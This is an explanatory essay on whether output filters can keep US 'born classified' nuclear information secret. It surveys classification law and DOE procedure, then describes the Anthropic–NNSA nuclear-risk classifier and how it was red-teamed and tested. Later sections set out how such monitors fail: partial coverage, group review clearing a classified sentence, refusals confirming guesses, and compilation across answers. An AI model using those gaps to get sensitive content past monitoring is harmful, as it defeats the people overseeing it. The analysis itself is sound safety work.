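# Can output filters keep born-classified nuclear information secret?

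## What born-classified information is, and what an output filter does

Born-classified information, legally called Restricted Data, is nuclear information that United States law treats as secret from the moment it exists, regardless of who produces it or what sources they use. Congress created the category in 1946 with laboratories and spies in mind.

AI language models raise a problem that Congress did not foresee. A model learns from an enormous body of public text, and it can combine in a single reply facts that different authors published decades apart. If that reply falls under the statutory definition, it is secret as the Department of Energy (DOE) reads the law, even though nobody stole or leaked a document and every source may still be on open library shelves.

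One possible remedy is an output filter, which checks a model's answers and blocks or flags some of them. Whether a filter can enforce such a rule depends on what the rule covers and what the filter can detect.

### The legal category

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three subjects. The first is the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The second is the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235. The third is the use of that material to produce energy, which includes civilian nuclear power. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category under section 142.

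The supporting definitions make the category wider than it looks. "Design" covers blueprints and specifications, the information in them, and the research data behind that information. "Research and development" includes "theoretical analysis", so a calculation on paper can qualify as easily as an engineering drawing. The definition of "atomic weapon" excludes the missile or aircraft that carries the weapon if it is a separable part.

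So the category consists of everything within the three subjects except what the government has released. The definition applies regardless of who wrote the data, whether the government owns them, whether somebody has already published them or whether disclosing them would do harm. Harm matters only when officials decide what to release. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* (1954), they must release data that they determine can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Someone who wants to know whether they may repeat a fact about reactors has to know both what the fact concerns and what the government has released.

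In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of his history of US security classification, Arvin Quist concludes that Restricted Data belongs to that category from the moment it originates, without anyone having to put it there. Private people can originate it, and someone without a security clearance could even produce Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. On Quist's reading, the Act forbids passing such information to people without authorization, but doesn't forbid anyone to work it out. This matters for an AI service because an output filter operates at the point where the information would pass to somebody else.

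In *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2022) notes that the Act would apply to a weapon design he came up with on his own, even though he is not a government scientist. This is why people call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Neither phrase comes from the statute, and Quist points out that the Act never expressly calls Restricted Data "classified". Readers infer that status from the provisions on declassification.

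The born-classified doctrine is less settled than its name suggests. Wellerstein reports that officials have used it mainly to encourage journalists, academics and companies to comply voluntarily, and the only court case to test it, over an article in *The Progressive* magazine in 1979, ended before the appeals court ruled. Current regulations also soften the doctrine. Under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, DOE presumes that new information within the definition is classified until an official decides, but the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must make a written determination before DOE classifies privately generated information.

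Most American secrets work quite differently. They are National Security Information, and they become secret only when an official decides so under an executive order. The order now in the regulations is President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets four conditions:

- an official with the authority to classify must make the decision;
- the government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced;
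- the information must belong to a listed category, such as military plans or intelligence methods;
- the official must expect damage to national security from disclosure, and be able to identify or describe that damage.

A retired officer who correctly infers an army's plans from newspapers has not created National Security Information, because no official has decided to classify it. The definition of Restricted Data doesn't require such a decision, so it doesn't exempt a weapon design that a private physicist infers from published sources.

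The two systems also differ in how secrecy ends. An official who classifies something under Obama's order must set a date or event for its release, usually no more than 25 years away, and no information may stay classified indefinitely. Restricted Data has no such deadline, and the Code of Federal Regulations prohibits automatically declassifying documents that contain it. Under either system, a leak does not by itself declassify information, so something a model found on a website may still be classified.

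The two systems partly overlap. The categories in the order include the development of weapons of mass destruction, and Wellerstein notes that a given nuclear secret frequently falls under both systems. But National Security Information starts from a decision to classify it and normally carries a marking, so a program could in principle compare outgoing text with marked originals. An answer that a model has assembled from public sources may have no secret original, so the filter has to judge it by its meaning.

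### How the category arose

The first atomic energy bill in Congress, sponsored by the War Department in 1945, would have let a new Atomic Energy Commission write its own secrecy regulations. According to Wellerstein, scientists, many of them veterans of the wartime Manhattan Project that built the bomb, feared that secrecy would keep expanding and lobbied successfully against the bill. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a replacement on December 20, 1945. His draft was close to the opposite of a born-classified rule, because it left basic science open and relied on the Espionage Act of 1917 to protect particular applications. Wellerstein compares this with tanks, where the details of one model may be secret but the idea of a tank is not.

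In early 1946, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, leaked news of a minor Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press. McMahon's committee rewrote the bill in the scare that followed. It replaced a section on the "dissemination" of information with one on its "control", which added a new secrecy category and severe penalties.

Wellerstein presents the leak as the turning point. Quist gives it a smaller role, saying that the spy news reinforced Congress members' existing worry about the Espionage Act and that the drafters had also found it hard to draw a line between basic science and related technical information. The two accounts are compatible. The drafting difficulty has outlasted the scandal, and a filter that lets a physics student ask about fission while withholding weapon information has to draw much the same line.

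In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress defined restricted data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on the production of fissionable material and its use for power, except for data that the Commission found it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". Congress deliberately made the category broad and deliberately allowed the Commission to remove information from it but never to add any. In McMahon's words, as Wellerstein quotes them, the Commission "can only reduce" and "can not enlarge" the scope of the crime. This limit reassured people who feared that the Commission would invent new secrets.

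Congress passed the Act of 1954 because American companies wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The Act relaxed the test for release from "adversely affecting" national security to "undue risk", and required a continuous review of what could be released. Congress barely changed the definition, adding "design" to "manufacture" and "utilization", and replacing "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material" and "power" with "energy". Quist concludes that the new law let a great deal of information reach the public over time, while information on atomic energy was still born classified.

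### How an output filter works

A developer who runs an output filter sends it the text of each answer before or shortly after the user receives it. The filter often also gets the question, and sometimes the whole conversation, because a short answer such as "yes" or a number means little on its own.

Most filters are built around a classifier, a program that assigns a label such as concerning or benign to a text. (In government offices, "derivative classifiers" are people trained to apply official guidance to documents.) Developers usually train the program on labelled examples. It then gives each new text a score, say between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the text resembles the concerning examples. The developer chooses a threshold, such as 0.8, and the system acts on every text that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 will usually catch more concerning texts, but also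 more harmless ones.

If a classifier gives a harmless text a higher score than a concerning one, any threshold that blocks the concerning text will also block the harmless one. A high score means that a text resembles what the labellers marked, not that it is legally secret. If the labellers misunderstood the rule, the classifier will consistently reproduce their mistake.

The system can respond to a high score by blocking the answer or flagging it. If it blocks, the user gets a refusal instead of the answer. To do this, the service must either hold the answer back until the check is complete, which makes the user wait, or check it while the model is still writing and cut it off partway, after the user has read the beginning. If it flags, the user gets the answer as usual, and the system records the exchange for a person or a second program to review later.

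Flagging works well for a developer who wants to find and ban people with bad intentions, because a reviewer can look at context and correct the classifier's mistakes. It works poorly for secrecy, because by the time a reviewer finds Restricted Data in a log, the user has already seen it. Blocking acts before the user sees the output, but each false positive means refusing someone with a legitimate question. A developer can combine the two, for instance by blocking only at very high scores and flagging at lower ones.

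Two other safeguards often appear alongside output filters. Developers can train a model so that it tends to decline certain requests, though this adds no separate check on what it writes. They can also remove particular documents from the training data. Removal is attractive for ordinary secrets but does less against born-classified information, because a capable model may infer a forbidden fact from permitted ones even if no forbidden document was in its training data. An output filter at least examines what the model produces, including any facts it inferred.

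### Measuring the errors

A recipe service that supplies a school might want to withhold every recipe containing peanuts. If its model writes 10,000 recipes and 20 contain peanuts, the base rate, or the share of all traffic that is concerning, is 0.2 percent.

Suppose the filter flags 19 of those 20. Its detection rate, the share of concerning items that it flags, is 95 percent, and one peanut recipe reaches the school. Suppose it also flags 1 percent of the 9,980 harmless recipes, perhaps because they contain the words "peanut-free". That makes about 100 false positives, harmless items that the filter flags. The kitchen now has about 119 flagged recipes, of which only 19, or 16 percent, contain peanuts.

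The general relation is short. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the share of harmless items that the filter flags and *b* the base rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With the same filter and a base rate of 10 percent, the result rises from 16 percent to 91 percent only because there are more peanuts to find. A developer who tests a filter on a collection in which half the items are concerning will therefore overestimate how well it will work in ordinary use, where almost nobody is asking for anything secret and the false positives affect students, historians and reactor engineers.

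Raising the threshold would spare more of those people but cause more misses. How many misses are tolerable depends on the harm each one does, which is hard to limit for secrets because a single answer that gets through can be copied indefinitely.

### What enforcement would require

To enforce the born-classified rule with such a system, a developer would first need a definition that labellers can apply to actual sentences. The statute alone does not provide one, because what it covers depends on a long series of decisions about what to release.

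The filter would then have to recognize both a single forbidden answer and a group of permitted answers that together reveal forbidden information. Officials have long dealt with the second problem in documents. Obama's order lets them classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal an association that none reveals separately, and DOE's regulations also provide for classification by association or compilation. A filter that examines one answer at a time can't detect a compilation spread across several answers.

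An output filter would also have to avoid confirming secrets through its refusals. If it refuses only when a user's guess is both correct and secret, a refusal reveals that the guess was correct. Someone would also have to prove that the filter works by measuring its detection rate on real examples of Restricted Data, which developers without security clearances are not allowed to see.

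## How classification law decides what is forbidden

In most cases, the Director of DOE's Office of Classification decides whether new nuclear information is Restricted Data. Everyone else who marks nuclear documents applies decisions the office has already made. The procedure is in Part 1045 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and a developer deciding which nuclear facts to block would naturally start there.

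### From a document to a decision

Suppose an engineer at a government laboratory writes a report containing a result that nobody has recorded before. A derivative classifier, a person trained to review documents in a subject they know from their own work, reads the report and looks for a classification guide that covers the result. A guide contains written instructions, usually for a single system, project or program, on whether specific pieces of information are classified and at what level. If a guide covers the result, the classifier follows it and doesn't have to work out what harm the result might do, because the officials responsible for the guide have already considered that.

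If the reviewer finds no guidance, they can't decide whether the result is classified. The report goes first to the official who manages Restricted Data for the agency, who may know of another guide, and then to the Director. The Director has 30 days to find out whether existing guidance already covers the result. If it doesn't, the Director makes an "initial determination" and must announce the outcome within 90 days of receiving the report.

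In the meantime, DOE's presumption of secrecy applies, and the agency must protect the report as at least Secret, the middle of three levels. The minimum was Confidential, the lowest level, until the Department of Energy (2018) raised it in a rewrite of the regulation, explaining that most Restricted Data is Secret.

Documents meant for the public get a stricter review. An ordinary derivative classifier can't clear them, so the Director or a DOE official with delegated authority has to. Every answer from a public chatbot is a public release, and an output filter would be doing these officials' review in the second or two before the user sees the text.

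### The Director's questions

The Act's definition contains no test of harm, but the regulation adds one. To classify new information, the Director must find that it falls within the definition and that its unauthorized release could "reasonably be expected to cause undue risk" to national defense and security. DOE therefore applies the Act's test for releasing information when first deciding whether to classify it, too, so a new fact can fall within the definition and still be unclassified.

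The Director starts with a list of prohibited reasons for classifying information. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare anyone embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not use classification to withhold information that concerns only the physical environment or public or worker health and safety.

The regulation names six areas of information that DOE generally presumes to be Restricted Data, including detailed weapon designs, the vulnerabilities of American weapons, and features of military reactors that civilian reactors don't share. It also names 14 areas that DOE generally presumes to be unclassified, including basic science, civilian power reactors (though not the technology for enriching uranium), and the general effects of nuclear explosions. Both presumptions allow exceptions, so they are only a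 starting point for deciding whether particular information is Restricted Data.

Some of these areas are closely related. For example, DOE presumes that general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are unclassified, but that details of the critical steps are Restricted Data. An encyclopedia article and a secret manual on the subject would share much of their vocabulary and differ mainly in how specific they are, so a program that recognizes topics would have trouble telling them apart.

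The Director then weighs seven criteria:

- whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would damage the credibility of the whole system;
- whether publication would help others develop countermeasures or otherwise endanger American weapons;
- whether it would significantly help potential adversaries to acquire or improve nuclear weapons, produce the materials for them, or make other military use of nuclear energy;
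- whether it would help terrorists;
- whether it would harm foreign relations;
- whether it would benefit the public, through debate, education or economic growth;
- whether it would help a government program by cutting costs or making the program more acceptable to the public.

To answer these questions, the Director has to know what is already in libraries, what a foreign weapons program is missing, and what the public would do with the information, none of which can be learned by reading a sentence. The answers for the same sentence can also change over time, because a fact that would have helped an adversary in 1960 may be common knowledge among engineers today. The regulation doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so two conscientious officials could apply them to the same fact and disagree.

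If the Director still has "significant doubt" about the need to classify after all this, the Director can't classify the information.

The procedure therefore has two opposite defaults. DOE treats the information as secret while the decision is pending, but significant doubt at the time of the decision counts in favor of openness. This combination is reasonable for an agency that can hold a report securely for 90 days while it decides. A chat service has to choose one default because its user is waiting. If it copies the temporary secrecy, it will refuse any request it is unsure about, and no Director will later lift the refusal. If it copies the rule about doubt, it will release answers it is unsure about and won't be able to take them back.

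### An easy case

A civilian power reactor still needs cooling after its operators shut it down because the radioactive products of fission continue to give off heat. This explanation is in any introductory textbook.

The statutory definition, read literally, covers this answer because the answer concerns the use of special nuclear material to produce energy. A filter trained only on the wording of the Act could well flag it. The regulation gives a different result. Its ban on withholding safety information might not apply, because the ban protects only information that bears "solely" on safety or the environment, and the answer is partly about engineering. The presumptions are clearer, since civilian reactors and basic physics are both on the list of topics presumed unclassified. The criteria also favor leaving the answer unclassified, because the fact is widely known, it gives no significant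 help to a weapons program, and people who live near a reactor have good reason to understand it. The Director would have no basis for classifying it, and in practice nobody would ask for a decision.

The same question about a submarine's reactor is harder. The textbook answer is still fine, because whatever naval and civilian reactors have in common is presumptively open. But DOE presumes that features found only in naval reactors are Restricted Data. To stop the model before it describes them, a filter would need a list of those features, and a complete list would reveal much of what the rule protects.

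### Information that private people produce

The engineer in the earlier example worked for the government. A company developing an AI model usually doesn't, at least when its model answers questions from the public. For private work, the regulation requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, rather than the Director, to make the decision in writing, and they can't delegate it. DOE must publish a notice of the decision in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, but the notice need not reveal anything about the information itself.

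DOE adopted these conditions in the late 1990s after public interest groups criticized the idea that private work could be Restricted Data at all, according to *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), an issue of Secrecy News, Steven Aftergood's newsletter for the Federation of American Scientists.

The rules do not settle whether a private discovery is classified before the Secretary signs anything. On one reading, which follows the Act's wording and the presumption of secrecy, the discovery is classified from the start and the Secretary's signature confirms it. But the regulation also defines classified information as information that somebody has "determined to be" Restricted Data, and it allows only two people to make that determination for private work. On this second reading, a private discovery is not classified until one of them acts.

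The second reading fits the regulation's text better and would be much more favorable to an AI developer. But relying on it carries some risk, because DOE can't narrow an Act of Congress by regulation, and a prosecutor could invoke the statute directly.

The government has rarely used the formal power. In June 2001 DOE announced that it had classified parts of a laser process for enriching uranium, which the Australian company Silex Systems had developed and the American company USEC had acquired. Secrecy News reported that this led to the first Federal Register notice under the new conditions, and that for more than twenty years the government had not used the Act to classify information originating outside government. The owners did not contest the decision, so no court examined it.

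Secrecy News later described the Silex case as the only one of its kind, then corrected itself. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the director of the Office of Classification, recalled at least one other case, which also involved separating isotopes with lasers. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, remembered that in the early 1970s the government had considered some of the laser fusion technology of KMS Fusion, a private company, to be classified. Both officials were relying on memory rather than a search of the files, so the true number may be higher than three. That is still very few cases for a power that, on paper, applies to every nuclear engineer and physicist in the country.

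Officials have relied much more on persuasion. Weston-Dawkes spoke of "a long history" of DOE approaching people in the private sector whose work might need review. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice instructing anyone working on isotope separation to tell the Commission once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on classification.

The United States has one other law that imposes secrecy on private ideas, and officials have used it far more. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defense agency can have the Patent Office order an invention kept secret if the agency's head believes that disclosure would harm national security. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, counted 6,149 such orders in effect at the end of 1958 and between 4,100 and 5,100 at any time over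 the next two decades. Many of them covered inventions by the government or its contractors. The committee objected that the system was "heavily weighted" against private inventors outside the defense world, and found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

The numbers probably differ because an inventor who wants a patent has to give the government a full written description, which officials can read before anyone publishes it. Officials have no similar chance to review a private physicist's idea or a model's answer. The 1972 notice tried to create such a checkpoint by asking people to come forward, and an output filter would create one by checking a model's answers automatically.

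For a developer, it also matters whether a model's answer is new. In its correction, Secrecy News distinguished the laser cases, in which private people had invented something, from disputes such as the one over *The Progressive*, in which a writer had arrived at information the government already held and had classified. A language model drawing on public text seems more likely to arrive at existing information than to invent something. The special conditions for private work may then give its developer little protection, because DOE could argue that it decided to classify the information long ago and that the model merely reproduced it. The regulation doesn't clearly settle this, because it refers to information that is "privately generated" but gives no rule for a private person who independently arrives at a fact already in a classification guide.

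### A boundary that moves

The list of forbidden facts has changed a great deal since 1946, mostly by getting shorter. The Department of Energy's *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001) describes the main stages. Until the mid-1950s, the government mainly released basic science. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, it turned to releasing information on commercial uses of atomic energy, in keeping with the 1954 Act's purpose. In the 1970s and 1980s, it withheld much information on weapons and isotope separation because of the Cold War. Officials reconsidered only after the Soviet Union collapsed and a policy of greater openness began in 1993.

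DOE acknowledged in the report that most earlier releases were ad hoc responses to the operational needs of the weapons complex. In February 1995 it began the first comprehensive review of nuclear weapons classification since 1946, when the physicist Richard Tolman prepared the original declassification guide for General Groves. Albert Narath, an executive at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, chaired the new review, and more than 80 senior people from DOE's laboratories and plants and from the Defense Department took part. For each technology, they asked whether disclosure would materially help a would-be nuclear state, a terrorist group or an existing nuclear power. They concluded that much of the technology for producing fissionable material was already widely available and that only a few items still needed protection.

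DOE published an unclassified version of the findings in December 1997. By the end of 2000, it had fully carried out 45 of the 72 technical recommendations for declassification. Of the rest, five were still under discussion between agencies, officials had dropped four, and 18 were approved but waiting for revised guides. Some reviewers' guides therefore still had the old rules for those 18 items, and a filter trained on labels from those guides would have learned the old rules too.

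In a more extreme case from the 1980 House report, the Air Force declassified a type of radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, partly because destroying the scrap as classified material would have cost about $650,000. But the secrecy order on the tiles' patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

DOE now has to review its guides at least every five years and declassify any topic that no longer meets the criteria. Anyone can also propose declassification, although a member of the public has to describe the information without knowing what the guide contains. A different official, the Director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security, uses the same seven criteria to decide whether to declassify.

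The Director of DOE's Office of Classification can also classify new information in a subject that DOE has already declassified, unless the information has spread widely in the open literature. And information can leave the Restricted Data category without becoming public. DOE and the Defense Department can jointly move information about the military use of nuclear weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which, despite its name, is still classified. They can also move it back. A list of permitted facts built from everything that had ever left the Restricted Data category would therefore include many military secrets.

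### A boundary that outsiders can't see

The presumptions and criteria are public, but most of the guides for applying them to specific facts are not. Many guides are classified, and agencies must safeguard even unclassified DOE guides and give them only to people who need them for their work. This is sensible, since a list of exactly which facts are secret would help people find them. As a result, a private developer can read the full rule and still not know how DOE applies it to a particular fact.

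Searching the open literature doesn't reliably show what is unclassified. Leaked information stays classified unless officials declassify it, which they will consider if the disclosure is sufficiently authoritative or credible. Official releases can also be mistakes. After Congress passed laws on this in 1998 and 1999, DOE began checking historical records that other agencies had already opened to the public, and it withdrew those in which it found Restricted Data. People with access to classified information are not allowed to confirm whether something in print is classified or correct.

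A fact that appears in ten library books may therefore be unclassified, either because DOE released it or because the Director would consider it too widely known to be worth classifying. It may also still be secret because DOE has never decided to release it. The books look the same in each case, which is a serious difficulty for a model trained on them. How often a fact appears in the training data suggests how widely known it is, but does not prove that anyone has released it.

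The procedure has also become less visible. The Department of Energy (DOE) rule issued at the end of 1997 required a written justification whenever officials departed from the presumptions, required an annual report on the program, and gave a role to an outside Openness Advisory Panel. DOE removed all three when it rewrote the rule in 2018, though the panel had already disappeared in 2006, when the Secretary abolished its parent board. DOE argued that the Director would justify any departure anyway while weighing the criteria, and that the public had shown no interest in the annual report, having requested it once in about twenty years. The 2018 rewrite also added the criterion about terrorists.

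The public showed little interest in the 2018 changes to the procedure. DOE received only one relevant comment, which concerned a deadline for appeals. But DOE also reported a significant increase in requests to declassify particular documents, so people did care about what was secret.

The procedure may be temporary. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule that would have made Part 1045 expire in July 2031 unless officials extended it. Most regulations in the package were to last only a year, but the Secretary allowed five for those that protect nuclear workers, sites, materials and information. DOE withdrew the rule on July 9 after critical comments, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). A companion proposal with the same provisions (Department of Energy, 2026) was still pending then. If Part 1045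 did expire, the Act's definition would stay in force, but the presumptions, the rule about doubt and the special conditions for private work would lapse. A filter designed around the regulation would then be more permissive than the law.

### What a filter designer could copy

A developer could reuse a fair amount of the procedure. The published presumptions could be used to sort training examples into broad groups, which would at least keep the filter from blocking most questions about physics, medicine and power stations. The list of forbidden reasons for classifying information is also worth copying, since a company might be tempted to block an embarrassing answer about a reactor accident on security grounds. Difficult cases could go to reviewers who know the subject, as they do at DOE. The developer could use the three classification levels to set blocking thresholds, with a lower threshold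 where disclosure would do more damage. It could also record which version of the guidance each label is based on, so that somebody can find and correct the affected labels when the guidance changes.

The rule about significant doubt is hard to copy in a filter. The Director's doubt is about whether secrecy is necessary, and it can arise even when the Director knows exactly what the text means. A developer might try to apply the rule by letting an answer through when the classifier's score is near the middle, but such a score reflects uncertainty about which group of examples the text resembles. A filter could assign a 99 percent probability that an answer describes part of a weapon without having any information about whether that part still needs to be kept secret.

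That judgment about consequences is the main thing a developer can't reproduce. It depends on intelligence about other countries, knowledge of American weapons, and legal authority that a private company doesn't have, so a company's decision that an answer is harmless doesn't declassify the information in it.

Without the guides, a developer could at best build a filter that recognizes subjects in which secrets are common. It would refuse some questions about weapons history that DOE declassified decades ago, and it would miss a classified detail in a field presumed to be open. To do better, the developer would need people with access to the guides to improve the filter without revealing their contents to the developer.

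## How a nuclear classifier was built without sharing the secrets

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, announced a classifier that identifies worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic runs a public chatbot, which NNSA does not, but its staff ordinarily can't see the secrets that some NNSA employees know. The two organizations built the classifier to look for signs of weapons development rather than for Restricted Data, which made the project possible but limits how much the classifier can do to enforce the born-classified rule.

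### Testing in a secure environment

The work began with red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and had until the following February to test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. The testers wanted to know whether people could misuse the models, for example to develop weapons. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reports that they worked in a Top Secret cloud on Amazon servers that DOE already maintained. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a top secret environment.

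In the secure cloud, the weapons experts could ask Claude whatever they liked and compare its answers with what they knew. If they had used the public version, the wording of a probing question might have revealed a secret, and a private company's servers would then have held a copy.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings, and it may not know them in detail. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report released with the model in February 2026, NNSA protects sensitive nuclear information by giving the company only "high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations of its own and doesn't publish NNSA's results. The company could therefore know roughly how worried the testers were without knowing which answers worried them.

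### A list of warning signs

After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators. According to Anthropic's announcement, NNSA designed them to separate potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it. The list may still be classified or unavailable to the public, and Anthropic did not include it in the announcement.

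A list of this kind can be much less sensitive than the secrets behind it. A bank can tell its guards to watch for visitors who ask about the alarm and the times of shift changes, without telling them how the alarm works. The guards will then notice suspicious questions, but they won't know whether a visitor's description of the alarm is correct.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that could assess conversations in real time, but the company did not explain how. Its staff may have used the list to label training examples or given it to an existing language model as instructions. Either way, if NNSA left something off the list because mentioning it would reveal a secret, the classifier could detect it only by chance.

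### Checking the labels with invented conversations

Anthropic then needed to check whether the classifier's labels matched the judgments of NNSA's experts. It had to protect its users' data, so it could not show the experts real conversations and ask which ones were dangerous. Any real examples of dangerous answers that NNSA supplied might have been classified.

Anthropic and NNSA used synthetic data, meaning invented prompts. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate a larger set, each with an expected label of harmful or benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier in response to NNSA's comments and repeated the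 process.

Invented prompts involve no real user's privacy. They also don't have to contain secrets, because a question can clearly come from someone trying to build a weapon without including the answer. An Anthropic spokesperson gave FedScoop only the privacy reason, but in its own account Anthropic gives equal weight to NNSA's need to keep information classified.

The choice of labels also protected NNSA's secrets. If its experts had marked each prompt "classified" or "unclassified", a few hundred answers would have let Anthropic infer roughly what the classification guides cover, and the company could have learned more by submitting prompts that differed in one detail. "Harmful" and "benign" reveal less, because a prompt can be harmful for many reasons, including the user's stated intent.

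Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the weapons queries, produced no false positives and labelled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly. These figures measure agreement with the labels on invented examples that Anthropic described as clear. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the remaining 5.2 percent as harmless conversations marked as harmful, and later corrected this to harmful conversations marked as benign.

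### What happened in ordinary traffic

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on a percentage of Claude conversations, which it called an experimental addition to its safeguards. The company described this as monitoring and did not mention blocking answers. If the classifier only monitors, a user who receives Restricted Data keeps it even if the classifier flags the conversation.

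Real conversations were messier than the invented ones. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that only discussed those events. A second stage, called hierarchical summarization, corrected these mistakes by reviewing multiple flagged conversations together. A question about a country's nuclear program can look suspicious on its own, but much less so alongside similar questions from people who have read the same news.

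Anthropic also reported that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from members of its red team, who entered them during routine tests without knowing the classifier was running. This is better evidence than another run on the synthetic set, because nobody wrote the prompts with this classifier in mind. But the employees were trying to sound dangerous, and someone with a real weapons project would have good reason not to. Anthropic did not report catching any such person.

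The limited deployment also matters more than the test scores may suggest. If the monitor covered a tenth of all conversations, for example, even a perfect classifier would miss about nine in ten of the concerning ones. Anthropic has not published the share it covers. Gaps in coverage can also be accidental, or at least hard for outsiders to see. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's separate classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

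### A concerning conversation and a classified answer

The classifier assesses whether a conversation is concerning, while the test under the Atomic Energy Act is whether information falls within a legal category, regardless of who is talking or what they want it for. The two tests often give the same result, but a concerning conversation may contain no information in that category, and a conversation that isn't concerning may contain some.

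| | The classifier flags the conversation | The classifier does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer contains Restricted Data** | A user presses for help with a weapon and receives a classified detail | A curious student receives a classified detail in an otherwise ordinary lesson |
| **The answer contains no Restricted Data** | A user asks for help with a weapon and the model refuses | A student asks why a reactor needs cooling after shutdown |

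When a user asks for help with a weapon and the model refuses, flagging the conversation is correct if the goal is to detect misuse. If the goal is to enforce a secrecy rule, the flag is a false alarm because nothing secret has left the system. The same is true if the model replies with facts that DOE released decades ago. The flags on discussions of the Middle East were false alarms by either standard, unless an answer happened to include a classified fact.

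The student who receives a classified detail is a bigger problem for the rule. The Act applies even though the student's purpose isn't worrying and most of the lesson is harmless. A historian or a journalist could receive a secret just as innocently.

Some misses will probably come from the subject of a conversation rather than how the user asks about it. DOE presumes that features unique to naval reactors are Restricted Data, but the classifier may treat a conversation about them as one about nuclear energy, a subject the indicators are not supposed to flag. NNSA may have covered this case in its list of indicators, which outsiders can't check, but it and Anthropic announced that the classifier's purpose was to detect weapons development.

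The second-stage review could even make the classifier worse at protecting secrets. A reviewer who sees that a group of people are discussing the news has good reason to stop suspecting them, but one of the answers may still contain a classified sentence. If the reviewer follows the procedure correctly and clears the whole group as harmless, that sentence will be cleared too.

### The case for a proxy, and its limits

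The indicator list is a proxy, something a developer can measure in place of something it can't. Its main advantage is that NNSA can share it. Engineers without clearances can read the indicators, see why the classifier made a mistake and correct it, which they couldn't do with a filter built directly from classified guides.

The list also focuses on harm, which the secrecy is mainly meant to prevent. A developer can't see how the Director of DOE's Office of Classification judged how much a particular fact would help adversaries or terrorists, but it can try to keep its model from giving them that help. A filter for weapons development will also let through most questions about civilian reactors, even though many of them fall within the literal wording of the Act.

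The two standards can also differ without anyone being worse off. By the end of 2000, DOE had approved 18 declassifications that it had not yet written into its guides. A filter based on harm would probably have let that information through without hurting anyone.

The argument against the proxy is that it can't certify that a developer has complied with the law. NNSA's experts checked labels on a few hundred test prompts. They did not review Claude's answers to the public, and agreeing that a prompt is benign does not determine whether the answer is classified. A developer could tell a prosecutor that its classifier marked a conversation as benign. This might help the developer by indicating good intentions, but it would not establish that the information was unclassified.

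NNSA's involvement could make this limit easy to forget, because "developed with NNSA" may sound like official approval of whatever gets past the filter. Neither organization claimed that. The proxy is arguably a better target than the legal definition for reducing the chance that a chatbot helps somebody build a weapon, since the definition covers a great deal of information that no weapon builder needs. But it is the wrong test for enforcing the definition, even with a higher detection rate.

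### The partnership in 2026

A dispute about military uses of AI put the partnership in doubt in early 2026. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On March 4 the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

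None of this concerned the nuclear classifier, but the order applied to NNSA because it is a federal agency. Two days after the designation, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Agencies had six months to phase the technology out. DOE had the classifier work to review, as well as a multi-year agreement with Anthropic that, according to AllMind's summary in *Working with the US Department of Energy*, could affect all 17 national laboratories.

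It is unclear what DOE decided. The Defense Department went ahead, and by September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That decision concerned the military's own systems, so it doesn't show whether NNSA still tests Claude.

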